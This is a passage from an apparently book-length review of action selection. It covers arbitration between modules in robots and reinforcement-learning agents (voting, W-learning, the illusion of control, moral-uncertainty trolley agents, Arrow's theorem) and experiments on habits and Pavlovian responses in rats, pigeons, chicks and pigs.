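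In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested a much simpler controller in Tyrrell's simulated world. Her first version only pursued, courted and inseminated mates. The animal lived for less than half a day on average, but it scored slightly over 2.0, about eight times as much as Tyrrell's version of Maes's network. Either the network was badly suited to this world or the implementation was poor, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

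Bryson's full controller ranked its plans by priority, with fleeing above mating and mating above looking for food. It followed one plan at a time, though more urgent plans could interrupt. She compared it with the free-flow hierarchy by running Tyrrell's own code. Her controller scored higher in the standard world (9.12 to 8.09) and in versions 1 and 2, but lower in version 3 (11.23 to 13.38). Over all four worlds, the difference was not statistically significant.

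When Bryson made food scarcer, her controller's lead over Tyrrell's in the standard world grew, with scores of 8.17 and 4.77. Her controller scored more than twice as much as his in version 2 but still lost in version 3. Part of its advantage may come from tuning. Bryson chose six important thresholds after 4,400 trials with random values, which raised the average score by 25 per cent, while Tyrrell had tuned his mechanism by hand for worlds with more food.

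The free-flow hierarchy was also harder to tune. It had 264 weights, 75 of which were not 1 or −1, while Bryson's controller had 26 thresholds. Because the hierarchy adds scores, their sizes matter, and each weight could cause a wrong choice. While improving her controller for version 3, Bryson removed the one part that looked for compromise actions. A voting arbiter can evidently do well in a complicated world, but an arbiter that ignores most preferences at any given moment can do about as well.

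### How much compromise gains

The computer scientist Frederick Crabbe studied the value of compromise between goals. His paper in *Modeling Natural Action Selection* (Bryson, Prescott and Seth, 2005) distinguishes goals that call for an action, such as reaching food, from goals that forbid one, such as keeping away from a predator. He had earlier studied an agent with two targets, either of which could disappear at any moment, such as a cat stalking two birds. The best possible compromise strategy did only slightly better than the best strategy of heading for one target at a time. Other known compromise strategies did worse than heading for the target with the higher expected value.

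Suppose a cat is ten metres from each of two birds, which are twelve metres apart. For every metre the cat walks, each bird has about a 5 per cent chance of flying off. If one bird leaves, the cat turns towards the other. A cat that heads straight for one bird catches a bird about 80 per cent of the time. If it walks towards the midpoint between them and chooses a bird when it gets there, it succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. The middle route brings it closer to both birds, but if both stay, it has to walk 14 metres instead of ten.

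In the 2005 paper, Crabbe turned to agents that have to reach one thing while avoiding another. Compromise helped here too, but often only a little, and the best compromise routes looked different from what people had expected. He thinks part of the disagreement about compromise comes from people using the word in different senses.

The benefit may also depend on what counts as an action. Crabbe's agents chose the direction of each step, and a step between two targets often serves neither of them well. Choosing a destination may leave more room for compromise. For example, someone who needs bread and stamps can go to a shop that sells both, even if a bakery would be better for the bread and a post office for the stamps. The delivery robot's call to the dispatcher is more like going to that shop than like walking between two birds.

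### When the compromise is to stand still

Animals with two opposed drives sometimes get stuck halfway. Lorenz described a goose whose neck trembled violently when a person offered it grain by hand, as it tried both to reach forward and to draw back. He thought it was probably tensing opposing muscles at the same time. He also watched cichlid fish threatening each other across a territorial border. When a fish advanced into its neighbour's territory, its tail drove it forward while its front fins rowed backwards, and the fins rowed harder the further it went.

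A robot that adds up preferences can stall in a similar way. Suppose its charger is one metre from a hot pipe. The goal module scores approaching the charger at 1.0, standing still at 0.6 and retreating at 0. The avoidance module scores them at 0, 0.6*r* and *r*, where *r* is the strength of avoidance. The totals are

approach = 1.0

stand still = 0.6 + 0.6*r*

retreat = *r*

When the arbiter adds the modules' scores, the robot approaches while *r* is below 0.67, retreats when *r* is above 1.5, and stands still in between, although neither module ranks standing still highest. If *r* is 2 divided by the distance to the pipe in metres, the robot stops three metres from the pipe and never reaches the charger. An arbiter that followed the stronger module would get it to about two metres, where it would start moving back and forth and also fail to reach the charger.

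As the battery runs down, the goal module's scores could rise until the robot moves again. For the robot to reach the charger, where *r* is 2, the scores would have to be more than triple their starting values. Until then, the robot uses up its battery while standing still.

Each score may be reasonable for a single moment, since standing still for a second delays recharging very little and avoids the heat, but the robot makes the same choice every second. One remedy is to have modules rate possible states of the world instead of voting for actions, as another publication titled *DAMN* describes. If the goal module gave a low rating to every state in which the robot was still uncharged, stopping halfway would no longer score almost as well as reaching the charger. The avoidance module would still give low ratings to the last two metres, so the designer would have to decide how much heat the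 robot should accept to recharge.

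## Modules that learn how strongly to bid

People set the weights by hand in most of the voting systems described so far. Modules can instead learn how strongly to bid through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. The Q-value of an action is the total reward a module can expect if the agent takes that action now and the best ones afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimates of these values after every step.

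Modular reinforcement learning gives each goal its own learner. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) illustrates the benefit with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to handle every combination of rabbit, food and wolf positions, which makes 25³ or 15,625 situations. Separate food and wolf modules each need only the rabbit's position and that of the food or the wolf, so each handles 25² or 625. But the modules share one body, so an arbiter has to choose between them.

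### Bidding the expected loss

The arbiter could follow whichever module has the highest Q-value, a rule that *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) calls Top-Q. But a module can have a high Q-value simply because it will do well whichever action the robot takes. Suppose a food module gives going west a Q-value of 10 and going south 9, while a predator module gives west 2 and south 6. Top-Q sends the robot west, even though going south would lower the food module's Q-value by only 1 and raise the predator module's by 4.

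Humphrys, in *Towards self-organising action selection*, proposed that each module should bid what it stands to lose if the robot disobeys it:

*W* = *Q*(own action) − *Q*(action taken)

Here the food module bids 1 and the predator module bids 4, so the robot goes south. Humphrys calls the method W-learning. Each module keeps a separate bid for every situation it can distinguish, and it needs no information about the other modules' goals. When the robot takes another module's action, the losing module compares the value it predicted for its own action with the reward it received plus the value of the new situation, and moves its bid towards the difference. If the other action was almost as good for it, the difference is small and the bid falls.

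The winner does not update its bid. If it did, it would be comparing its own action with itself, and its bid would fall to zero. The losers' bids settle at zero or above, so one of them would always catch up and the competition would never end. When the winner's bid is fixed, the lead changes only when a loser's bid rises above it. Bids cannot rise forever, because the amount each module can lose is limited.

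The delivery robot from the voting example shows how W-learning differs from adding scores. The goal module scores staying in the lift at 1.0 and rolling out at 0, while each learned module scores staying at 0 and rolling out at 0.7. Under W-learning, the goal module's bid of 1.0 beats each learned module's bid of 0.7, so the robot stays in the lift however many copies of the learned module it has. But if someone doubles all the rewards of one learned module, its bid rises to 1.4 and the robot rolls out.

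### A foraging robot and 125 reward settings

Humphrys tested W-learning on a simulated robot that had to carry food to a nest while avoiding predators that moved at random. One of the robot's three modules received a reward for picking up food, one for arriving at the nest, and one for losing sight of a predator. None received a reward for the whole task. Humphrys tried five sizes for each reward, from 0.1 to 0.9, which made 125 combinations.

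The best forager had a food reward of 0.7, a nest reward of 0.1 and a predator reward of 0.5. It gathered 7.22 pieces of food per 100 steps. Raising the nest reward to 0.3 cut this to 3.06, with the task and the other two rewards unchanged.

A likely reason is that the nest module senses only the direction of the nest, so its bid is the same whether or not the robot is carrying food. For the robot to forage well, this bid must be below the food module's bid when the robot is empty and above it when the robot is loaded. If the nest module bids too high, the robot goes home without food.

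Increasing the reward for food could also reduce the amount of food gathered. With the nest reward at 0.1 and the predator reward at 0.7, Humphrys reports these results:

| Reward for picking up food | Food gathered per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |

Humphrys gives one score for each setting, so chance during learning may explain some of these jumps. The robot's success at the task did not change smoothly as the rewards changed. His claim that designers can shift control smoothly between modules by adjusting the rewards may still be true of how often each module wins.

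He also used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, to choose the rewards. In one of the resulting robots, the food module bid between 0.084 and 0.195 when the robot was carrying no food, and the nest module never bid more than 0.083, so the robot nearly always looked for food first. Once it had picked some up, the food module's bids fell below zero and the nest module usually took over.

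A negative bid means that the module receives more reward when the robot takes a different action from the one the module proposes. The food module could receive no more reward until the robot had dropped its load at the nest, but the module had no information about the nest's location, so it depended on the nest module for its next reward.

The genetic algorithm gave the predator module more control when the penalty for meeting predators was higher. The module controlled 16 per cent of situations when one meeting cancelled out one piece of food, and 63 per cent when it cancelled out 100 pieces. At the higher penalty, the robot met no predators but gathered 2.6 pieces of food per run instead of 3.65.

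### The illusion of control

After each step, a Q-learning module moves the value of the action just taken towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*y*, *b*)

Here *r* is the reward, *y* is the new situation, *b* stands for the possible next actions, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent's next action will be the one the module ranks highest. This makes sense for a learner that controls the agent alone, but when modules share a body, another module may choose the next action. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the agent makes worse choices when its modules learn this way. Researchers call this problem the illusion of control.

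Suppose the delivery robot can either leave a parcel at the front desk or take it down a corridor to the recipient. Leaving it at the desk is worth 6 to the robot's delivery module. Taking the corridor is worth 10 if that module keeps control to the end and 0 if it doesn't. The far end of the corridor is wet, and a safety module scores crossing the wet floor at −12 and everything else at 0. The arbiter adds the scores, and *γ* is 1.

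At the wet floor, crossing scores 10 − 12 = −2 and turning back scores 0, so the robot always turns back. But at the entrance to the corridor, the delivery module's value assumes that the robot will cross, while the safety module's value assumes that it will turn back:

| Module | Front desk | Corridor, with Q-learning | Corridor, learning from actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 6 | 10 | 0 |
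| Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 0 |

With Q-learning, the robot chooses the corridor, turns back at the wet floor and delivers nothing. Repeating the trip doesn't help, because the delivery module learns that turning back is worth 0 but still values crossing at 10, and Q-learning uses the highest value.

A method called Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next, *b*′:

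*r* + *γ* *Q*(*y*, *b*′)

The delivery module's value for the corridor then falls to 0, and the robot goes to the front desk. If the floor were dry on some days, so that the module kept control on a fraction *p* of trips, the corridor would be worth 10*p*, and the module would choose it only if *p* were above 0.6.

Sarsa suits an arbiter that adds Q-values. If you add up the modules' updates, you get

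Σ *rᵢ* + *γ* Σ *Qᵢ*(*y*, *b*′)

which is the update of a single learner whose reward is the sum of all the modules' rewards. Russell and Zimdars conclude that the agent then finds the best policy for that sum. With Q-learning, each module can assume a different next action, and no single action may deliver all the rewards that the modules have counted on.

W-learning has the same weakness, because Humphrys's modules use Q-learning. When the robot takes a different action from the one a module proposed, the module calculates its loss as if it would regain control at the next step. If other modules control the robot for ten steps, the real loss may be much larger than the module's bid.

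In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) agree that modules which plan as if in control overvalue situations where the other modules disagree with them. But they find that a common alternative, which they call agnostic planning, is inefficient around danger zones. Gupta and colleagues kept Q-learning even though it inflates values in this way, partly because it can learn from stored experience more easily than Sarsa. They rely on the arbiter to learn how much weight to give each module's values.

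### Two ethical theories in one agent

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) demonstrated the illusion of control with versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. The agent had two modules. The utilitarian module counted the people harmed, and the deontological module penalized harm that the agent itself caused. The designer's degree of belief in each moral theory, called its credence, set the weight of that theory's module.

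In one version, the agent could stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but first had to lie to a guard who was protecting him. The utilitarian module put no penalty on lying, while the deontological module penalized it, though much less than pushing. Lying and then not pushing is bad by both standards, since the agent has told a lie and saved nobody.

With Q-learning, the agent often lied without then pushing the man. The utilitarian module voted strongly for the lie because its Q-value was calculated as if the agent would push the man next, but the deontological module then won the vote on pushing. When the modules learned from the actions the agent actually took, lying without pushing almost disappeared, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the few remaining cases to unstable training. They trained each version only once, but the result matches what the theory predicts.

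They also tested what happens when one module's scores are on a different scale. In the classic version, the agent can divert the trolley from *X* people towards one bystander. The utilitarian module scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −*X*. The deontological module scores them at −*k* and 0. If the credence in utilitarianism is *c* and the arbiter adds the weighted scores, the agent diverts the trolley when

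*c*(*X* − 1) > (1 − *c*)*k*

With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley only to save more than two people when *k* = 1, and more than eleven when *k* = 10. Ecoffet and Lehman compared these two values and found that the agent's choices changed substantially. Yet both values describe the same deontological preferences, and no fact about ethics determines how many units of rule-breaking equal one injured person.

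One solution is to give each module the same budget of votes. Ecoffet and Lehman trained modules to use this budget in whatever way best served their own theory, so the scale of the scores no longer mattered. But the modules learned to put all their votes on the action their theory ranked highest, even when little was at stake. In the classic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence therefore always won, however many people were on the track. When two decisions shared one budget, the modules saved some votes for the second if the first mattered less, so the stakes had some influence.

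All-out voting also prevented compromise. In another version, the agent had three options:

| Module | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With five people on the track and equal credences, simple addition gives the three options totals of −5, −3 and −5, so diverting the trolley, at −3, is the best compromise. The modules that had learned to vote almost never produced that outcome.

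Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried setting the votes with a fixed formula instead. The arbiter subtracts the average from each module's scores and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Multiplying all of a module's scores by ten then changes nothing, and the agent does choose compromises. But an option that both modules score low can now change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which the utilitarian module scored at −300 and the deontological one at −10. The agent never chose it, but did nothing in many situations where it had previously diverted the trolley.

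They averaged the spread over many situations, but a single decision shows the effect. Suppose there are five people on the track and the credence in utilitarianism is 0.6. Without the doomsday action, the weighted vote is 1.2 for diverting the trolley and 0.8 for doing nothing. When the doomsday action is included, the utilitarian module's scores are so spread out that its preference for diverting shrinks to 0.02, while the deontological preference for doing nothing shrinks only to 0.09.

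### Arrow's theorem and the ideal arbiter

According to Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, no arbiter can avoid every fault of this kind. They rely on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, it concerns procedures that turn people's preferences into a single collective ranking. Simpkins and Isbell set out the argument for modules roughly as follows:

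1. An agent made of modules is like a society, and its arbiter is like a voting rule.
2. The arbiter should work for any possible set of modules.
3. If every module prefers the same action, the arbiter should choose it.
4. The choice between two actions should not depend on whether a third is available.
5. Multiplying all of one module's Q-values by the same number should not change the choice.
6. No module should get its way every time.
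7. When there are three or more actions, no arbiter can meet all these conditions.

An example shows how they can clash. Suppose one module ranks staying in the lift first, then calling the dispatcher, then rolling out. Another ranks calling first, then rolling out, then staying. A third ranks rolling out first, then staying, then calling. Two of the three modules rank staying above calling, two rank calling above rolling out, and two rank rolling out above staying. If the arbiter chooses staying and the phone then breaks, a majority vote between the two remaining options picks rolling out, so the availability of calling has affected the choice between staying and rolling out.

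The usual reply is to give up the fifth condition. If all the modules measure reward in the same unit, the size of a score is informative, and an arbiter that ignores it makes worse decisions. Adding the Q-values then meets the other conditions. An action that every module prefers has the highest total, and a third option does not change the totals of the other two. No module always wins, because the others can outweigh it.

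This reply works when one team designs all the rewards, or when someone has divided a single overall reward between the modules. It is harder to use when people combine modules built separately. For example, a goal module might score actions by minutes of delay, while a learned policy scores them by how often people took them in its training data, and neither set of scores provides a way to convert between the two.

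The theorem rules out an arbiter that works for every set of modules, but an engineer usually needs one that works for a particular set. Choosing a module at random for each decision also avoids the impossibility, but it is risky. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an agent with a credence of 0.1 per cent in a theory that favours shutting down the internet. If the agent picked a theory at random for each decision, in proportion to credence, the chance of a shutdown would reach about 63 per cent after 1,000 decisions.

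### Arbiters with their own reward

Bhat and colleagues accepted a "benevolent dictator", a module that arbitrates between the others. Simpkins and Isbell built one, called Arbi-Q, for their rabbit. It learns which module to put in control in each situation, using a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success. It doesn't use the modules' Q-values, so their scales don't affect its choice. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an arbiter that added Q-values did worse, but Arbi-Q did as well as before.

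The drawback is that someone has to write the overall reward. Arbi-Q also always follows one module's first choice, so it cannot find compromise actions. Gupta and colleagues designed an arbiter that can. In each situation, it gives every module a weight between 0 and 1, adds the weighted Q-values, and learns the weights from the agent's overall reward. It can therefore reduce the influence of a module whose rewards are on a large scale without ignoring that module. The arbiter beat both Arbi-Q and unweighted addition on the rabbit's task and on a racetrack. In the video game Qbert, it played about as well as a standard single learner after less training.

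In both designs, the overall reward affects the arbiter's decisions only through learning. If the objective changed, the arbiter would keep favouring the same modules until it had learned from the new reward. These agents therefore have no goal module in the sense used here.

### Several learners or one

An engineer could avoid arbitration by adding all the rewards together and training a single learner. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with arbitration between modules in a simulated world with four resources in different places. The agent had to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, close to a set-point of 5. Each level fell steadily unless the agent stood near the matching resource.

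One agent had a single neural network. The other had four smaller networks, one for each level, that together were about the same size as the single network, and it added their Q-values. Dulberg and colleagues tuned the settings for the single network and reused them for the modules, so the tuning did not favour the modules.

The modular agent reached stable levels sooner than the single network. The single network did better the longer it spent trying random moves at the start of training, but the modular agent needed almost no random moves to match or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module takes the agent to its own resource, the others learn about places they would not have visited, so conflict between modules can be useful during learning.

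Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far outside the range the networks had been trained on. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The way they calculated reward may explain part of this difference. The single network's reward was the reduction in a combined drive,

*D* = √(Σ *dᵢ*⁴)

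where *dᵢ* is the distance of each level from its set-point. Suppose three levels are off by 1 and one of them returns to 5. If the fourth level is at its set-point, the single network receives a reward of 0.32. If the fourth level is stuck at 20 and still counts in the formula, the reward is only about 0.002. A module receives a reward of 1 for the same change in both cases. The single network may therefore have had almost no incentive left to look after the other levels.

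The four levels also had the same set-point and reward formula. Their Q-values were therefore on a common scale, which is when simple addition should work.

Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, trained the modules and the arbiter together. The simulated agent had to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. Four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring, each proposed a movement and a priority *p*. The arbiter gave controller *j* the weight

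*αⱼ* = exp(*pⱼ*) / Σ exp(*pₖ*)

and averaged the proposed movements using these weights. After training, the weights were typically about as uneven as if one controller had 99 per cent, so the arbiter was close to winner-take-all. Staples had encouraged this by penalising evenly spread weights during training.

Over six training runs, the modular agent scored −2,799 on average (higher is better), compared with −3,778 for a single network with memory and −4,728 for one without. The network without memory trained unstably, so the one with memory is the fairer comparison. The modular agent's scores varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 964 against 628. With only six runs of each, the difference in averages could be due to chance.

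None of the agents did the task well. Each step close to the predator lost the agent at least 25 points, so a score of −2,799 suggests that even the modular agent spent about a hundred steps per episode within the predator's reach. Uneven weights don't show that the arbiter switched controllers at the right moments, because they would also appear if it nearly always favoured one controller. The modular agent also had its own memory and sense of direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the arbiter.

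## Habits and reflexes that defeat goals in animals

A module that has learned how strongly to bid can keep bidding after its reward has lost its value. Similarly, a rat may keep working for food it no longer wants, and a pigeon may lose a meal by pecking at the light that signals it.

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of control over behaviour. Under goal-directed control, an animal chooses an action based on what it expects the action to produce and how much it wants that outcome now. Under habitual control, a familiar situation triggers an action that earned rewards there in the past, whatever the outcome is worth now. Under Pavlovian control, a cue that predicts food or danger triggers an inborn response, such as approaching or freezing, whether or not the response helps. The goal-directed system is the closest thing an animal has to a goal module, because an experimenter can change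 the value of an outcome without changing the rest of the task.

### Making the food unwanted

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects pellets and wants them, or simply because pressing has been rewarded in that box before. Drummond and Niv (2024) trace these two explanations to the psychologists Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike, respectively. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the pellets lose their value.

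Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food, and the other an aversion to the free food, by making the rats ill after they ate it. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less.

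The test works only if the lever delivers nothing. If it delivered pellets, the rat could learn from their taste that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without them, the rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it learned about the food. Illness alone can't explain the result, because both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

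### What practice changes

Adams later gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the food. The rats given 100 then pressed less than rats whose food was still good, but those given 500 pressed just as much because pressing had become a habit.

Practice doesn't always have this effect. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats extensively on two actions that each earned a different food. When one food lost its value, the rats still worked less for it. An action's distance from the food may also matter. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes an experiment in which rats had to press a lever and then go to a food tray. Even after long training, their visits to the tray depended on the food's current value, though this effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled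 several groups of rats.

Brain lesions can separate the two kinds of control. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, keep responding to the food's value however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, ignore it even after only moderate training. When experimenters switched off a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, in overtrained rats, the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. Their goal-directed system could apparently still guide the choice after overtraining, but it no longer controlled lever pressing.

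### Control by the less uncertain system

Daw and colleagues explain these findings with two systems that both estimate how likely an action is to lead to a reward the animal wants. One plans by predicting the sequence from lever to pellet to tray, and uses the pellet's current value. The other stores a single Q-value for each action, much as a Q-learning module does, with no record of which reward the value came from. Each system also estimates its own uncertainty, and for each action the animal uses the value with the smaller variance.

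Planning makes better use of limited experience, because finding one new food pellet immediately changes the estimates for all the actions that lead to it. Stored values take longer to learn. But looking up a stored value adds almost no error, while every step of planning adds some because an animal can't explore every possible future.

Some invented numbers show how practice can hand control to the habit. After *n* rewarded trials, let the variances be

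planning = 0.005*s* + 0.1/*n*

stored value = 0.006 + 0.3/*n*

Here *s* is the number of steps the planner has to look ahead, which is two for pressing the lever and one for going to the tray. For simplicity, the stored values for both actions are equally uncertain.

| Rewarded trials | Planning, lever | Planning, tray | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
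| 100 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Suppose the rat then stops wanting the food. The planner's value for pressing drops to 0, but the stored value is still 0.9. The rat acts on whichever value is less uncertain. After ten training trials that is the planner's value, so the rat presses less. After 100 it is the stored value, so the rat keeps pressing. Planning still controls what the rat does at the tray, so it may press for a pellet and then not fetch it.

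The same numbers can explain why rats with two actions and two foods stayed goal-directed. If the task might change, old experience becomes less relevant. If only the last 100 trials count, each action gets about 50, too few for its stored value to become less uncertain than the planner's. Daw and colleagues reproduced these patterns in simulations, although they aimed to match the general pattern rather than the rats' exact response rates.

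The rule works poorly when a goal changes suddenly. The stored value's uncertainty depends on experience with the lever, so it stays low when the rat learns to dislike the food somewhere else. The stored value is now wrong, but an arbiter that compares only variances gives it control.

The rule also doesn't necessarily save effort. Planning always takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value (Kool, 2018), and if the animal has to plan before it can compare the two variances, it has already used that extra time and those resources. Daw and colleagues suggest that the animal could instead decide at each step whether looking further ahead is worth the effort.

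Recent experiments suggest that habit formation depends on more than the number of presses. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats learned to press two levers, presented one at a time, for two different foods. Rats that could earn a reward every 90 seconds on average later responded to devaluation, but rats that could earn one every 15 seconds did not, even though they had two actions and two foods. The rats on the faster schedule also received more food, so either the rate or the amount could have produced the habit.

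### The missing habits in people

If practice turns actions into habits, people who have practised a task heavily should also keep working for rewards they don't want. A 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to confirm this. Its 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those trained for one day pressed less.

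*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to reproduce the result, two of them with the snack task. In another, participants learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, so pressing the pedal for that wrist no longer served any purpose. People who had done 99 training trials were no more likely to keep pressing it than people who had done six.

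Two more replications of the snack study also found no effect of training time. But many participants in both groups kept pressing for the unwanted snack, and the researchers suggested that a single day was enough to form a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that a person who is full may still want a snack for later, in which case pressing for it is goal-directed.

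They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by changing it from a gain to a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training had no more effect than one, and most adjusted their responses to the new values. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two replications, apparent habits were again more common where the devaluation had worked less well. This is good evidence against habits after one day of training in this task, but it doesn't show that people lack habits.

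The difference in error rates between valued and devalued outcomes can be small even when it is clear. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* (2025), people responded for devalued outcomes on 10.2 per cent of trials and made errors on 6.8 per cent of trials where the outcome was still valuable. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for much of the responding for devalued outcomes.

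People may form habits but suppress them when they have time to think. In some experiments, participants fell back on old responses when they had to respond very quickly, but chose correctly when they had longer. But *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from two kinds of test, one that devalued an outcome and one that changed which response a cue called for. A habit that appears in only one test may reflect how that test works.

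Another way to test for habits is to make a response prevent the reward it used to earn. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found that this didn't reveal habits either. The evidence for a shift from goal to habit is therefore much stronger in rats than in people.

### Systems that share the work

The two systems may cooperate instead of competing for control. Daw and colleagues note that an animal could plan part of the way and use a stored value for the rest, much as chess players look a few moves ahead and then judge the position from experience.

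Such an animal can make the same mistake even when nothing overrides its planner. If planning stops before it reaches the devalued food, the planner relies on an outdated stored value and favours pressing. Restoring control to the planner wouldn't help unless it also planned further ahead.

Planning can also correct stored values in advance. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an established method called Dyna-Q, in which an agent uses its model of the world to imagine experiences and learns from them as if they were real. Suppose a rat did this after the food became unwanted. If each imagined press moved the stored value a tenth of the way towards 0, about twenty presses would take it from 0.9 to 0.11, and the habit would be nearly up to date by the time the rat returned to the lever. Overtrained rats that keep pressing evidently don't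 do this, or don't do it enough.

On another account, practice joins several actions into a single unit. The goal-directed system chooses whether to start the sequence, but then the whole sequence runs. A rat that decides to press a lever might therefore complete steps it would have rejected if it had evaluated each one separately.

Habits might also depend on how much control the animal applies at that moment. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, set out to test whether insensitivity to value is built into habits or comes from the system that controls them. They predicted that cues for a devalued reward would increase activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which they expected to reflect greater control. On this view, an animal with enough reason to override a habit could do so even if the habit's value was wrong.

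### Pecking that cancels the food

Pavlovian responses can defeat a goal even when the animal still wants the outcome. If a small disc lights up whenever food is coming, pigeons start to peck it, although the food arrives whether they peck or not. When experimenters changed the rule so that a peck cancelled the food for that trial, the pigeons pecked less but didn't stop, so they kept losing food.

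The response can appear without earlier rewards for approaching food. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks so they had no chance to approach or peck at food or water. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements towards it. They did not do this for a key that signalled sand.

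Devaluation tests can miss Pavlovian control because, as Guidi and colleagues point out, Pavlovian responses often adapt quickly when an outcome changes in value. A pigeon might stop pecking once it no longer wanted the food, which would make the pecking look goal-directed. But pigeons kept pecking even when it cancelled their meals, which shows that the pecking wasn't goal-directed. To detect both habits and Pavlovian responses, an experimenter has to change the outcome's value in one test and the effect of the action in another.

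### Chicks that chased their food away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a narrow runway with a food cup that moved whenever the chick did, in the same direction. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick, and for the other 20 it moved half as far.

If the cup is 20 centimetres away and moves twice as far as the chick in the same direction, a chick that runs 10 centimetres towards it increases the gap to 30. If the chick walks 10 centimetres away instead, the gap shrinks to 10. When the cup moves only half as far as the chick, running 10 centimetres towards it reduces the gap to 15, so the usual approach works, though slowly.

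Each chick had 100 trials, with up to a minute to reach the cup in each. Chicks that had to walk away from the food succeeded on 35 per cent of trials when only the cup moved, and on 22 per cent when the walls moved with it. The other chicks succeeded on 99 and 94 per cent, respectively. Most of the unsuccessful chicks chased the food, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. Once Hershberger switched the mechanism off, every group succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials.

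Dayan and colleagues, in a paper on Pavlovian control discussed below, treat this as an approach response defeating a learned action. Hershberger instead thought that a chick chooses what it wants to see up close, and an automatic control loop moves its legs to bring that about. On his account, the chick in the altered runway was still pursuing its goal, but the loop's corrections made the error larger.

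The chicks that had only a moving cup fit the Pavlovian account better. Shiny tape marked the place where chick and cup would meet, and most of these chicks learned to walk to it. Later they began to turn towards the cup too soon, which drove it away, and each chick that had improved got worse again. Hershberger described this as a conflict between going to the tape and going to the cup. These chicks had already performed the action that worked, so ignorance alone doesn't explain their later failure.

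One chick in the runway with moving walls did unusually well, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials. It walked sideways with its head up, facing the tape instead of the cup. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup like the others.

### Pigs that stopped delivering coins

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes pigs that learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank in return for food. At first the pigs worked quickly. After some weeks or months, they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins some two metres, and didn't earn enough food in a day.

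A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together, as raccoons do with food. Chickens had learned to hit a toy baseball by pulling a loop, but when the Brelands removed their cage, the birds chased the ball and pecked it. The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because trained behaviour gradually gave way to the species' natural methods of handling food. The drift got worse when the animals were hungrier.

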